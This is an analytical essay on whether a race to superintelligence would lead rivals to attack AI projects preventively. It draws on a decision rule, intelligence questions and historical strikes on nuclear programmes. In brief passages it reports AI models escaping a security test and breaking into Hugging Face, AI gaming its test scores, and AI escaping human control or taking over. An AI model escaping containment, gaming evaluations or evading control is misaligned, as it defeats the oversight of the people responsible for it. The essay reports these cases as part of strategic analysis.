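Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* examines the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who holds both has to expect rivals to treat an American project as a threat to their existence, and perhaps to attack it.

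In their account, the advantage also has to arrive suddenly. If military power grew gradually with AI, other states could keep up, and if they saw early on that a project would end in dominance, they could stop it. The trailing state has to act before the leader finishes, because a leader it could still deter afterwards would have no decisive advantage. They call such an attack preemptive, though it is more accurately preventive.

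They allow for three cases in which a race would not carry a significant risk of war:

1. The rival does not understand what superintelligence would mean. This contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed.
2. The leader keeps the project secret, which they think the scale of the work probably makes impossible.
3. The rival believes that it can win the race itself, which requires a close contest that the United States might lose.

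The need for a close contest is a problem for supporters of a race, who want a commanding lead. Such a lead would give China or Russia a reason to attack. In the rule, a rival that expects to win has a low b. As it falls behind, b rises, while the leader's data centres may be no harder to hit. Katzke and Futerman add that advocates of an American project give Beijing and Moscow clear reason to worry, citing Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2024 of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

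This is a strong argument against the view that a state must race because superintelligence would be decisive, but it is less useful as a forecast. It assumes a high value of b, so it cannot show that any government will come to believe superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who doubts that it would be can reject both the need for a race and this reason to fear a war.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that b is high for now, because they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also doubt that s is high, because eliminating a rival's AI programme might not be feasible and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. But they do not rule out a preventive attack. They write that states have gone to war in the past when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and they think a government would be especially likely to take the risk if the rival's leading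 AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Such evidence would overcome policymakers' disbelief, but it would not make the rival's programme easier to destroy or its nuclear weapons less dangerous.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction for a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI on its own can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They compare this to mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Because they consider sabotage relatively easy, they believe the leading AI states are already in this position. In the terms of the rule, they think that s is high and C is low, whereas Rendall and colleagues are unsure that s is high. The nuclear comparison is weakened by the difference in what a state stands to lose. Nuclear retaliation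 would destroy its cities, whereas sabotage may set it back only a few months, a risk it might well accept for a chance at dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Those measures would lower b and s.

These writers differ mostly over how strongly governments will come to believe in a decisive advantage and how well an attack would work. *Demonstrating Restraint*, which also notes that estimates of preventive conflict vary widely, suggests that a leading state might only need to make its adversaries more confident that it would not trample them. That fits the rule because the rule has a threshold. If a rival would attack at a belief of 0.6 and is now at 0.65, a small change in belief would be enough to prevent a war, though a rival at 0.9 would need much more persuading.

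### The nuclear objection

A trailing state that attacked would face a leading state with nuclear weapons. A nuclear reply could harm it as much as the domination it feared, or more, so the risk would seem prohibitive for any government that wanted its country to survive.

The reply is that fear for survival also raises L. A government that expected to lose its independence for good might rate that as badly as a nuclear war. Suppose that it does, and that r is the chance that its attack leads to one. Leaving its other costs aside, C is r × L, L cancels from both sides, and the rule becomes:

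s × b > r

With s at 0.5 and b at 0.9, the government should attack if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is below 45 per cent. With b at 0.2, the limit is 10 per cent. Both limits halve if it considers nuclear war twice as bad as domination. So the reply works only for a government that is convinced of the danger and thinks it can attack without much risk of a nuclear response.

Katzke and Futerman give reasons why a government might think so. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or perhaps tactical nuclear ones, and hope to keep the war limited. Both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange, so the United States might not retaliate with nuclear weapons for the loss of some data centres. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a non-nuclear option might make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke full retaliation. The trailing state's own nuclear weapons would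 also help to keep r low, because the leader would have to fear their use if it escalated. If the leader's research later made those weapons useless, the trailing state would lose that protection. A trailing state that believed this would see a limited attack as safer now than at any later time.

In a phrase Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that they could prevent this by force without starting a general war that would destroy them anyway.

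The trailing state's weapons also matter in a way the reply does not address. L is enormous only if the leader can impose its will, which it cannot do while the trailing state can still retaliate. Fear for survival is therefore a reason to attack only if the trailing state expects its own deterrent to fail. IAPS considers this unlikely because even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise nuclear weapons before the rival realised and intervened. Fearon also considers it unlikely for well-protected forces. If a trailing state shares that view, its b is low and it can wait, however alarming the leader's research looks. If it doubts its own submarines and command systems, the nuclear objection is much weaker.

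### A crisis that begins over Taiwan

A government that would never start a war over a data centre might still attack one during a crisis that began over something else. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would worsen tensions between the United States and China and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

A trailing state might be more willing to attack during a war over Taiwan, because the war would already have caused many of the losses it would otherwise risk by attacking. If the two states were exchanging fire, bombing a data centre might add only 10 to what each expected to lose, instead of 30. With s at 0.5, the trailing state would then need to believe only that b was above 0.2. Attacking or blockading Taiwan could also let China pursue a claim it has held for decades while cutting off part of the leader's supply of advanced chips, although China might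 lose access to the same chips.

Fearon's analysis suggests another reason, which is that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept. Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning a war and would lose the equivalent of 0.2 of what is at stake by fighting. Both will accept any settlement that gives each of them between 0.3 and 0.7. If AI-enabled weapons raised the chance of winning to 0.6 for whichever side attacked first, each would need at least 0.4 to have no reason to attack. The acceptable settlements would then run from 0.4 to 0.6, half the earlier range.

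Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not reason that someone was bound to attack whatever the diplomats agreed, and they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer. He thinks first-strike advantages more plausibly make other causes of war worse, by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would keep. He argues that Germany, Austria and Russia therefore needed to send relatively few signals of intent in 1914 to commit themselves to war.

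## What rivals can see and what they believe

Whether a trailing state attacks depends heavily on b, the probability it assigns to the leading state gaining a decisive advantage and using it. A government has to estimate b from limited evidence about another country's companies, and it interprets that evidence according to what its leaders already think AI can do.

### Why there is no test day

After the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb, on 29 August 1949, US aircraft collected debris that only a nuclear explosion could have produced. The debris left little doubt about the test, and President Truman announced it less than four weeks later. But by then the Soviet Union already had a working bomb. To stop the programme, the United States would have needed good information years earlier.

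A rival would see no definite sign that a research loop had begun. IAPS considers whether self-improvement could serve as a red line, beyond which a rival would sabotage the leader's project, but finds it too "fuzzy and continuous". The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose over about half a year, and nobody could name the week a loop began or show that one has begun.

A leader could exploit this by adding chips and enlarging its training runs in steps, each too small to seem worth a war. IAPS answers that a vague line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably fly more aggressively if it knew that no NATO country ever would. A vague line may restrain the leader, but it doesn't help the trailing state decide when to act.

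Progress may also be uneven. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory describe five stages leading to AI that improves itself without people, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In the early stages AI makes improvements that engineers have specified, and in the last it improves the methods of improvement. The researchers expect a fairly clear path in software and larger obstacles in robotics and scientific discovery. A laboratory could therefore be far along in software and barely started in robotics, and its rival would have to decide which mattered more. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, a system may also raise its test scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests. The laboratory itself may therefore not know whether its AI has really improved.

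*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes some thresholds that companies have set for themselves. Anthropic's is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. One of OpenAI's is AI that has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A rival might treat an announcement that a company had crossed its threshold as the test day that AI research otherwise lacks, but the company would do the measuring and choose when to announce the result.

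A laboratory could also move half its chips from answering customers' questions to running automated researchers without constructing any buildings. Satellite pictures would look the same, and power use might hardly change. The software loop, which would run fastest, would therefore leave the fewest physical traces, while a loop that depended on new chip factories would be slow and hard to hide.

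A company also does not have to release its best model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. One was OpenAI's flagship, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. 钟 (2026) soon reported these details in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, so readers there learned of the unreleased model because of the accident.

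### What a foreign intelligence service could read

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. The metrics are meant for companies, governments and independent researchers, but they also rate how sensitive each one is, which is a rough guide to how hard it would be for a foreign intelligence service to get. By those ratings, a service could expect something like the following from the seven metrics most relevant to the loop.

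| Metric | Where a foreign service might find it | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Companies publish them | Companies may leave out weak results or unreleased models |
| Number of researchers | LinkedIn and hiring announcements | Numbers may stay high until AI takes over the last human task |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | Partly from estimates, exactly only from internal accounts | Dearer chips or larger training runs also raise it |
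| How a company divides its chips between customers and AI researchers | Rough estimates from spending, details only from inside | More efficient models need fewer chips for the same research |
| How researchers spend their time | Internal tracking software, if the company has any | A change of priorities looks much the same |
| What AI may do without human approval | An internal policy document | Staff may not follow the policy |
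| AI's part in major decisions | A well-placed person | Staff may understate it |

Most of the figures an intelligence service could observe from outside a company have several innocent explanations. How the company divides its chips would reveal more, but companies guard that information closely. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that in 2024 many stopped disclosing even the computing used for their main training runs. European law still requires some disclosure.

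The list of what AI is allowed to do without approval might be the best target for a spy. It could be short, and if it included starting large training runs, a rival would learn more from it than from a year of satellite photographs.

Even good access might give late warning. Most of the metrics record past automation, and the last step may barely register. Suppose again that AI does its share of the research instantly. When that share rises from zero to 50 per cent, research goes twice as fast. When it rises from 90 to 99 per cent, research goes from 10 to 100 times the old pace, unless it runs short of chips. But a service that tracked the share would see a jump of 50 points in the first case and 9 in the second.

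Rivals can track data centres more easily than algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises plans that rely on monitoring computing power, chips and data centres, because progress may come from new algorithms, model designs or better ways of learning from data. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

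China can probably watch its rival more easily than the United States can. The United States has at least a dozen laboratories developing leading models, and AI Frontiers describes their security as lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a state that watches its own citizens carefully. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls every leading American laboratory "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", but the public version is redacted, which makes the claim hard to check. Americans can, however, download and study the many models that Chinese firms release publicly.

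Rivals can see some indicators without spying. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means a better model. The company offered it as a way to follow progress and help pace development. A foreign analyst could also use it to judge how good the models had become, but not how much of the development work AI had done.

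A government might want its rival to see more, to reassure it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments collect some of the metrics they propose confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, which would hide which company was ahead. But if a government held the detailed figures, a spy would need access to only one office instead of every laboratory.

Spying also has dangers. AI Frontiers points out that watching a rival's progress differs little from stealing its secrets to get ahead. A leading state that found an intruder in its network could not tell which the intruder was doing, and might hurry to use its lead. Either state might also spread false information to seem further behind than it was.

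### Whether uncertainty restrains or provokes

RAND left open whether uncertainty would restrain leaders or push them to act. Critics of deterrence by sabotage stress that it could push them to act. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, Washington mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence, and the United States begins sabotage. A government could also make the opposite mistake, missing a new kind of model and losing the race. If it thinks only that second mistake is fatal, it will accept many false alarms. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi treats ignorance as a reason to act, because a state facing superintelligence does not know what is coming but knows that it may soon be too late.

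The rule for attacking shows when uncertainty restrains a government. With the values used earlier, the trailing state attacks if b is above 60 per cent. Suppose b starts at 20 per cent, and the state has a weak intelligence source that raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases where the danger is real and in 20 per cent of cases where it is not. In 100 such cases, 20 would be dangerous, and 16 of those would produce an alarm. The other 80 would be harmless, but 16 of those would also produce an alarm. An alarm therefore raises b to 16 in 32, or 50 per cent, and the state does not attack.

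The table gives the same calculation for other starting beliefs, and for a strong source that detects 95 per cent of real dangers and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of harmless cases.

| b before any report | Weak source, after an alarm | Weak source, after no alarm | Strong source, after an alarm | Strong source, after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 6% | 83% | 1% |
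| 30% | 63% | 10% | 89% | 2% |
| 70% | 90% | 37% | 98% | 11% |

A government that initially sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that its rival is close to a decisive advantage never attacks on a single report from the weak source. One that starts at 70 per cent would attack with no evidence, and holds back only if the source reports nothing alarming. Poor evidence leaves each government close to what it already believed, so its starting belief matters more than almost anything a spy could add. Uncertainty therefore restrains sceptical governments much more than frightened ones.

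Worst-case readings make this much more dangerous. Suppose analysts who were blamed for missing DeepSeek become so determined not to miss anything again that they raise an alarm in 95 per cent of real dangers, but also in 60 per cent of harmless cases. For a government that starts at 30 per cent, an alarm should now raise b only to 40 per cent. If its leaders don't know that the analysts have changed their standards, they will still raise b to 63 per cent after an alarm and attack. They would attack in about 70 cases out of 100, and 42 of those 70 would have involved no danger.

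Repeated reports can also create false confidence. Two independent alarms from the weak source would raise a government's estimate from 20 per cent to 80, but many reports about AI research trace back to one company's announcement. Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads appeared in the Indian and Chinese press within days. An analyst who counted each article as new evidence would soon be far too confident.

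A state unable to see the loop would also have trouble hitting it, which is a reason for restraint that the argument from ignorance leaves out. If it did not know which data centres ran the AI researchers, it would have to attack many, and afterwards it could not be sure that the research had stopped. In the rule, poor information lowers s, the chance that an attack works, as well as making b uncertain. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the threshold would rise from 60 to 100 per cent, and no alarm would justify an attack.

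AI Frontiers also warns of a spiral in which each state expects the other to attack a project that is close to superintelligence, and so attacks first. This seems less likely when the targets are data centres, because a state that can destroy only those has to be almost sure that it will be attacked before it strikes first in self-defence.

### What Chinese writers seem to believe

In November 2026, days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the Chinese journal *Qiushi* published an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

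The translation is open to dispute. Some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, as the looser "intelligence burst". 爆发 also describes volcanic eruptions and outbreaks of disease, whereas a bomb going off is normally 爆炸. A reader who expects the technical idea of a feedback loop will find it in the phrase, but another might see only a period of very fast progress. The article does not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

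Whatever the phrase means, the danger in the article is AI that escapes human control, whereas the fear behind a preventive attack, as described so far, is that the United States would use obedient AI to dominate China. The July commentary by 钟 also focuses on loss of control, which it treats as a real risk and blames on the American preference for market-led development with little attention to safety. It objects to countries that put their own security above everyone else's, but it does not predict that the United States will disarm China. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), a February interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed why safety should come first.

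Fear of losing control could still lead to an attack. IAPS points out that a superintelligence that took over both countries would be no better for China than American domination. If Beijing feared such a takeover, an American promise not to threaten China would not help much, because the danger would not come from American intentions. But the United States would face the same danger, so it would have its own reason to slow down.

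Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported in June that Chinese companies were trying to close the gap with American laboratories in self-improving AI. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, plans to put about 60 per cent of the net proceeds of a $5 billion funding round into its next models and a "fully self-training" system. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reports that the company's co-founder Tang Jie calls self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence and also warns of new risks to human oversight. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

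These people want to build the technology, but joining a race doesn't mean they expect to lose everything by coming second. They also admit their weaknesses. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that China lacked advanced chip-making machines and enough people willing to take very risky bets on new approaches. He thought Chinese teams could usually master an approach within months once someone else had shown that it worked. A state that expects to catch up quickly has less to fear from a rival's lead, unless automated research lets the rival gain much more in those months.

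Analysts who follow China mostly describe doubt about superintelligence. IAPS judges that influential people in China are more often sceptical than Americans that today's language models will scale up to it. To jacquesthibs, Chinese AI companies seem to take general intelligence seriously but not yet superintelligence. The scholar Di Dongsheng compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a quest for divine enlightenment. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di expects the American AI bubble to burst and prefers specialised systems that bring practical returns. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in her introduction to the essay that China's leadership has so far also seemed to favour the pragmatic approach.

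Chinese officials consider AI vital, though mostly for economic reasons. Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), presents faster AI development as a strategic question for China and a driver of industrial change. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research academy for information technology, published the article in *Qiushi* in May.

Taken together, this evidence suggests that Beijing belongs in the upper rows of the table, not at IAPS's 70 per cent. That figure is a forecast of the chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power from a sole American superintelligence, and it is that high largely because IAPS expects Chinese awareness to grow. The public evidence may understate Beijing's current concern, because party outlets print what the party wants people to read, and a government that feared an American breakthrough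 might prefer not to say so. The Chinese military has noticed the subject. On 21 January 2025 its newspaper printed an article on how artificial general intelligence would change warfare, which *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* makes available in English. If Chinese intelligence has penetrated the American laboratories, some officials may also know far more about the loop than the commentators do.

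### What Americans say and do

American writers are much more open about decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring one, and says in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, that China could compete once its leaders "wake up" to general intelligence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that American economic and military dominance would evaporate if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. Aschenbrenner is a former researcher and Axios is a news outlet, so neither speaks for the government, but President Trump's slogan about winning AI and the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project are official enough for a foreign analyst to quote.

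Washington's actions fit less well. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would approve licences to export Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended it, arguing that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence being close and that progress seemed to have reached a plateau. The advances of 2026 have made the claim about a plateau out of date, but the first point helps test what Washington believes. A president who expected these chips to decide within a few years who dominated the world would be unlikely to let his main rival buy them. He might do so if he thought the contest was mainly about markets, or that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

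The tone had changed by November 2026, when Trump said that superintelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on some joint guardrails. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and warned that coming models could automate AI research, improve themselves beyond human abilities and speed up weapons research. Wang also co-authored *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicted that rivals would sabotage such projects. A member of Congress responded to Wang's warning by calling for a ban on superintelligence.

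When American executives warn their own country about superintelligence, people in Beijing read the warnings too. The July commentary on the *Qiushi* website cited OpenAI's disclosures, Elon Musk's forecast that AI may surpass human intelligence by 2030, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes human control entirely to support its case. It also gave the sceptical view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

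### Telling a rival about the danger

Such warnings could make an attack more likely even if nothing changed in the laboratories. A government whose starting belief is 10 per cent moves to 31 per cent after an alarm from a weak source, and does nothing. If briefings and translated essays first raise its starting belief to 30 per cent, the same alarm takes it to 63 per cent, and it attacks. IAPS lists raising China's awareness of the risks of racing among the steps that would make sense for people who want sabotage to work as a deterrent, since a government has to believe in the danger before it will threaten war over it.

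Chinese laboratory leaders now discuss self-improvement in public, so keeping quiet would not keep Beijing ignorant. It might only delay Chinese leaders' understanding of the danger, and understanding it late could be worse than understanding it early. In Powell's model, two states can keep adjusting their terms if power shifts gradually, and the same is probably true if belief shifts gradually. A government that dismissed the loop for years and then became convinced of it within a month would have little time to negotiate.

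An adviser's choice of what to explain also affects b and s. Explaining how fast research might accelerate raises b. Explaining that copies of the leader's model would survive the loss of its data centres lowers s, which weakens the case for an attack.

Warnings do less harm when the rival has a good way to check them. If b starts at 30 per cent, a government with the weak source attacks in 38 cases out of 100, and 14 of those attacks are mistakes. With the strong source it attacks in 32, and only three or four are mistakes, because a quiet report lowers b to 2 per cent. But the strong source also detects more of the real dangers, so a leader that intends to dominate its rival has a strong incentive to keep the rival uncertain.

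## What states have done when a rival was about to pull ahead

No government has had to decide whether to attack a rival over its AI research. Several have had to decide whether to bomb an enemy's nuclear plants before the enemy had a weapon, and their choices are probably the best evidence about preventive attack. Like a state watching a rival automate AI research, they had to guess from poor intelligence how close the enemy was to succeeding, and they expected to lose power if it did. Their decisions also test the earlier rule that a state attacks only if the loss it expects to prevent is greater than the loss it would suffer by attacking.

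### Two rivals the United States did not bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build one. The Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so a preventive attack would have been less risky than one between great powers at any time since. Some people wanted to use this advantage, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who proposed that Washington threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy.

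President Truman's government thought it had time. In July 1949 the CIA put the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb in mid-1953, and the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The government also had few bombs to attack with, about a dozen in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its intelligence services knew little about where the Soviet bomb plants were. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but not to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

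This case fits badly with Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The United States knew its nuclear monopoly would end and did not attack to preserve it. But it had too few bombs to be confident of winning a war with them, and a state with a monopoly on very advanced AI might be more confident.

Some Americans still favored preventive war after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants within a week if ordered to. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union during the 1950s.

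The next case was China. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and Fuhrmann lists the options Kennedy's officials considered, including tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

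Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then studied the effects of a Chinese bomb and concluded that it would not alter the military balance enough to justify an unprovoked attack. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers agreed that they would rather see China test a bomb than start a war to prevent it, and China tested one a month later. In the rule's terms, American officials had lowered their estimate of L, their loss if they did nothing.

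They would also have had trouble choosing a target. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and they thought a plant at Baotou was producing it. The bomb used enriched uranium instead, so a raid on Baotou alone would probably have been an act of war without delaying the test.

### One reactor, and what came after it

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq, which had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and that Israel would not have survived. The threat he feared seemed to depend on one building, and Iraq was in no position to retaliate because it was at war with Iran. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

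Fuhrmann reports that Iranian jets had already hit the same reactor in September 1980 but did only minor damage. Iran had declined Israel's 1977 proposal for a joint attack on Iraq's programme, but changed its mind after Iraq invaded. This supports the earlier point that a war begun for other reasons makes this kind of attack easier to order.

Whether the Israeli raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is still disputed. Its defenders point out that Iraq had no working plutonium programme afterwards and no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dan Reiter argued in 2005, and Richard Betts in 2006, that the raid's success was largely an illusion. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium for weapons, and both French technicians and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more into a secret programme to enrich uranium.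 Critics often say its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) goes further, arguing from Iraqi sources that the attack set off a determined weapons programme that had not existed before.

The disagreement is mostly about what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, and nobody can observe that. He might have expanded the programme anyway once the war with Iran was going badly. The critics seem to have the better case in arguing that the raid pushed Iraq's work out of sight. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were.

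Israel's 2007 strike on Syria seems to have been a clearer success. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the Air Force could destroy it easily, but he expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country. Israel bombed the reactor in September and said nothing publicly, which let the Syrian government pretend that little had happened. Syria bulldozed the site, few leaders condemned Israel, and there is no sign that Syria built another reactor. It had relied on foreign help for a single project, so it had much less to rebuild with than Iraq did.

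Attacks on working industrial programmes have mostly just delayed them. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. The raid set production back by a few months. The Allies had to keep attacking, and in 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry Germany was using to move the heavy water out of Norway.

### Iran since 2025

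More than a decade before anyone bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, Fuhrmann warned that such an attack was less likely to succeed than the ones on Iraq and Syria. Iran had uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Qom, a conversion centre at Isfahan and several other important sites, so destroying one of them would not stop the programme.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, air defences, military commanders and scientists. On 22 June the United States dropped its heaviest bunker-piercing bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, the enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, and fired missiles at Isfahan. Iran had spent decades building allied militias and missile forces that might have deterred such an attack. But Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the most important militia, the year before, so the attackers had less retaliation to fear than they would have a few years earlier.

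President Trump announced that the raids had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the raids, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the raids, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the uranium was.

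The raids did not settle the conflict. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran that followed in 2026. Whatever part the nuclear programme played in the decision to go to war, the raids had left Iran's enemies with less information about what it still had.

Iran's stock of uranium is the most discouraging part of this case for an attacker that wants to stop AI research. Iran could have moved it by truck before the bombs fell, and a copy of a model is even easier to move. The attacker would also probably learn less afterwards about where the research was happening.

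### What predicts an attack

Famous raids are a biased sample, because governments have also planned attacks and then dropped them. Fuhrmann's survey includes several of these.

| When | Who considered an attack | Target | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | Israel attacked first and destroyed Egypt's air force |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa's enrichment plant | The United States would not help |
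| 1981 | Libya | Dimona | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in joining |
| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Fear of condemnation, among other reasons |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea's nuclear plants | The likely cost of a war, then a diplomatic deal |

India came closest. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid might well have led to war.

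*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) analyses a data set of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's nuclear facilities. Its statistical tests found that this was more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, or when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

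The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, since the 95 per cent range runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers later reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same result. That rules out a slip in the calculation, but the evidence is still limited because states so rarely attack nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann counts a little more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state attacked such facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, most of them during wars already under way.

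Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This is surprising, because American and Indian officials gave those reasons for holding back. The discrepancy may partly be because the study counts raids that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Fear of retaliation could have stopped many raids at the last stage without stopping governments from planning them. The study also covers only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show that a government would ignore the risk of nuclear retaliation.

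The first and third predictors describe the United States and China fairly well, since the two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and their interests diverge. The second makes an American attack on Chinese AI laboratories look more likely than a Chinese attack on American ones. All the strikes on non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey hit countries that were not democracies, even though democracies such as Britain, France and India also built the bomb. There is therefore very little precedent for the scenario that most worries writers on AI, in which an authoritarian state attacks a democracy that is pulling ahead.

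### When the rival already has nuclear weapons

There has been at least one attempted preventive strike on a nuclear-armed state, though the political scientist Kenneth Waltz found such strikes hard to imagine. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1991 Gulf War, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The missiles landed nowhere near the reactor, and Israel did not retaliate. But Iraq was already under heavy attack from an American-led coalition, so it had less to lose than a state at peace.

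The Soviet Union came closer to a deliberate preventive attack in 1969, after fighting broke out on its border with China. China had tested its first nuclear bomb five years earlier and had only a small arsenal. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack, and in October China returned to talks about the border. Moscow may have wanted the threat to be heard more than it wanted to carry it out, and if so, it got some of what it wanted without a war.

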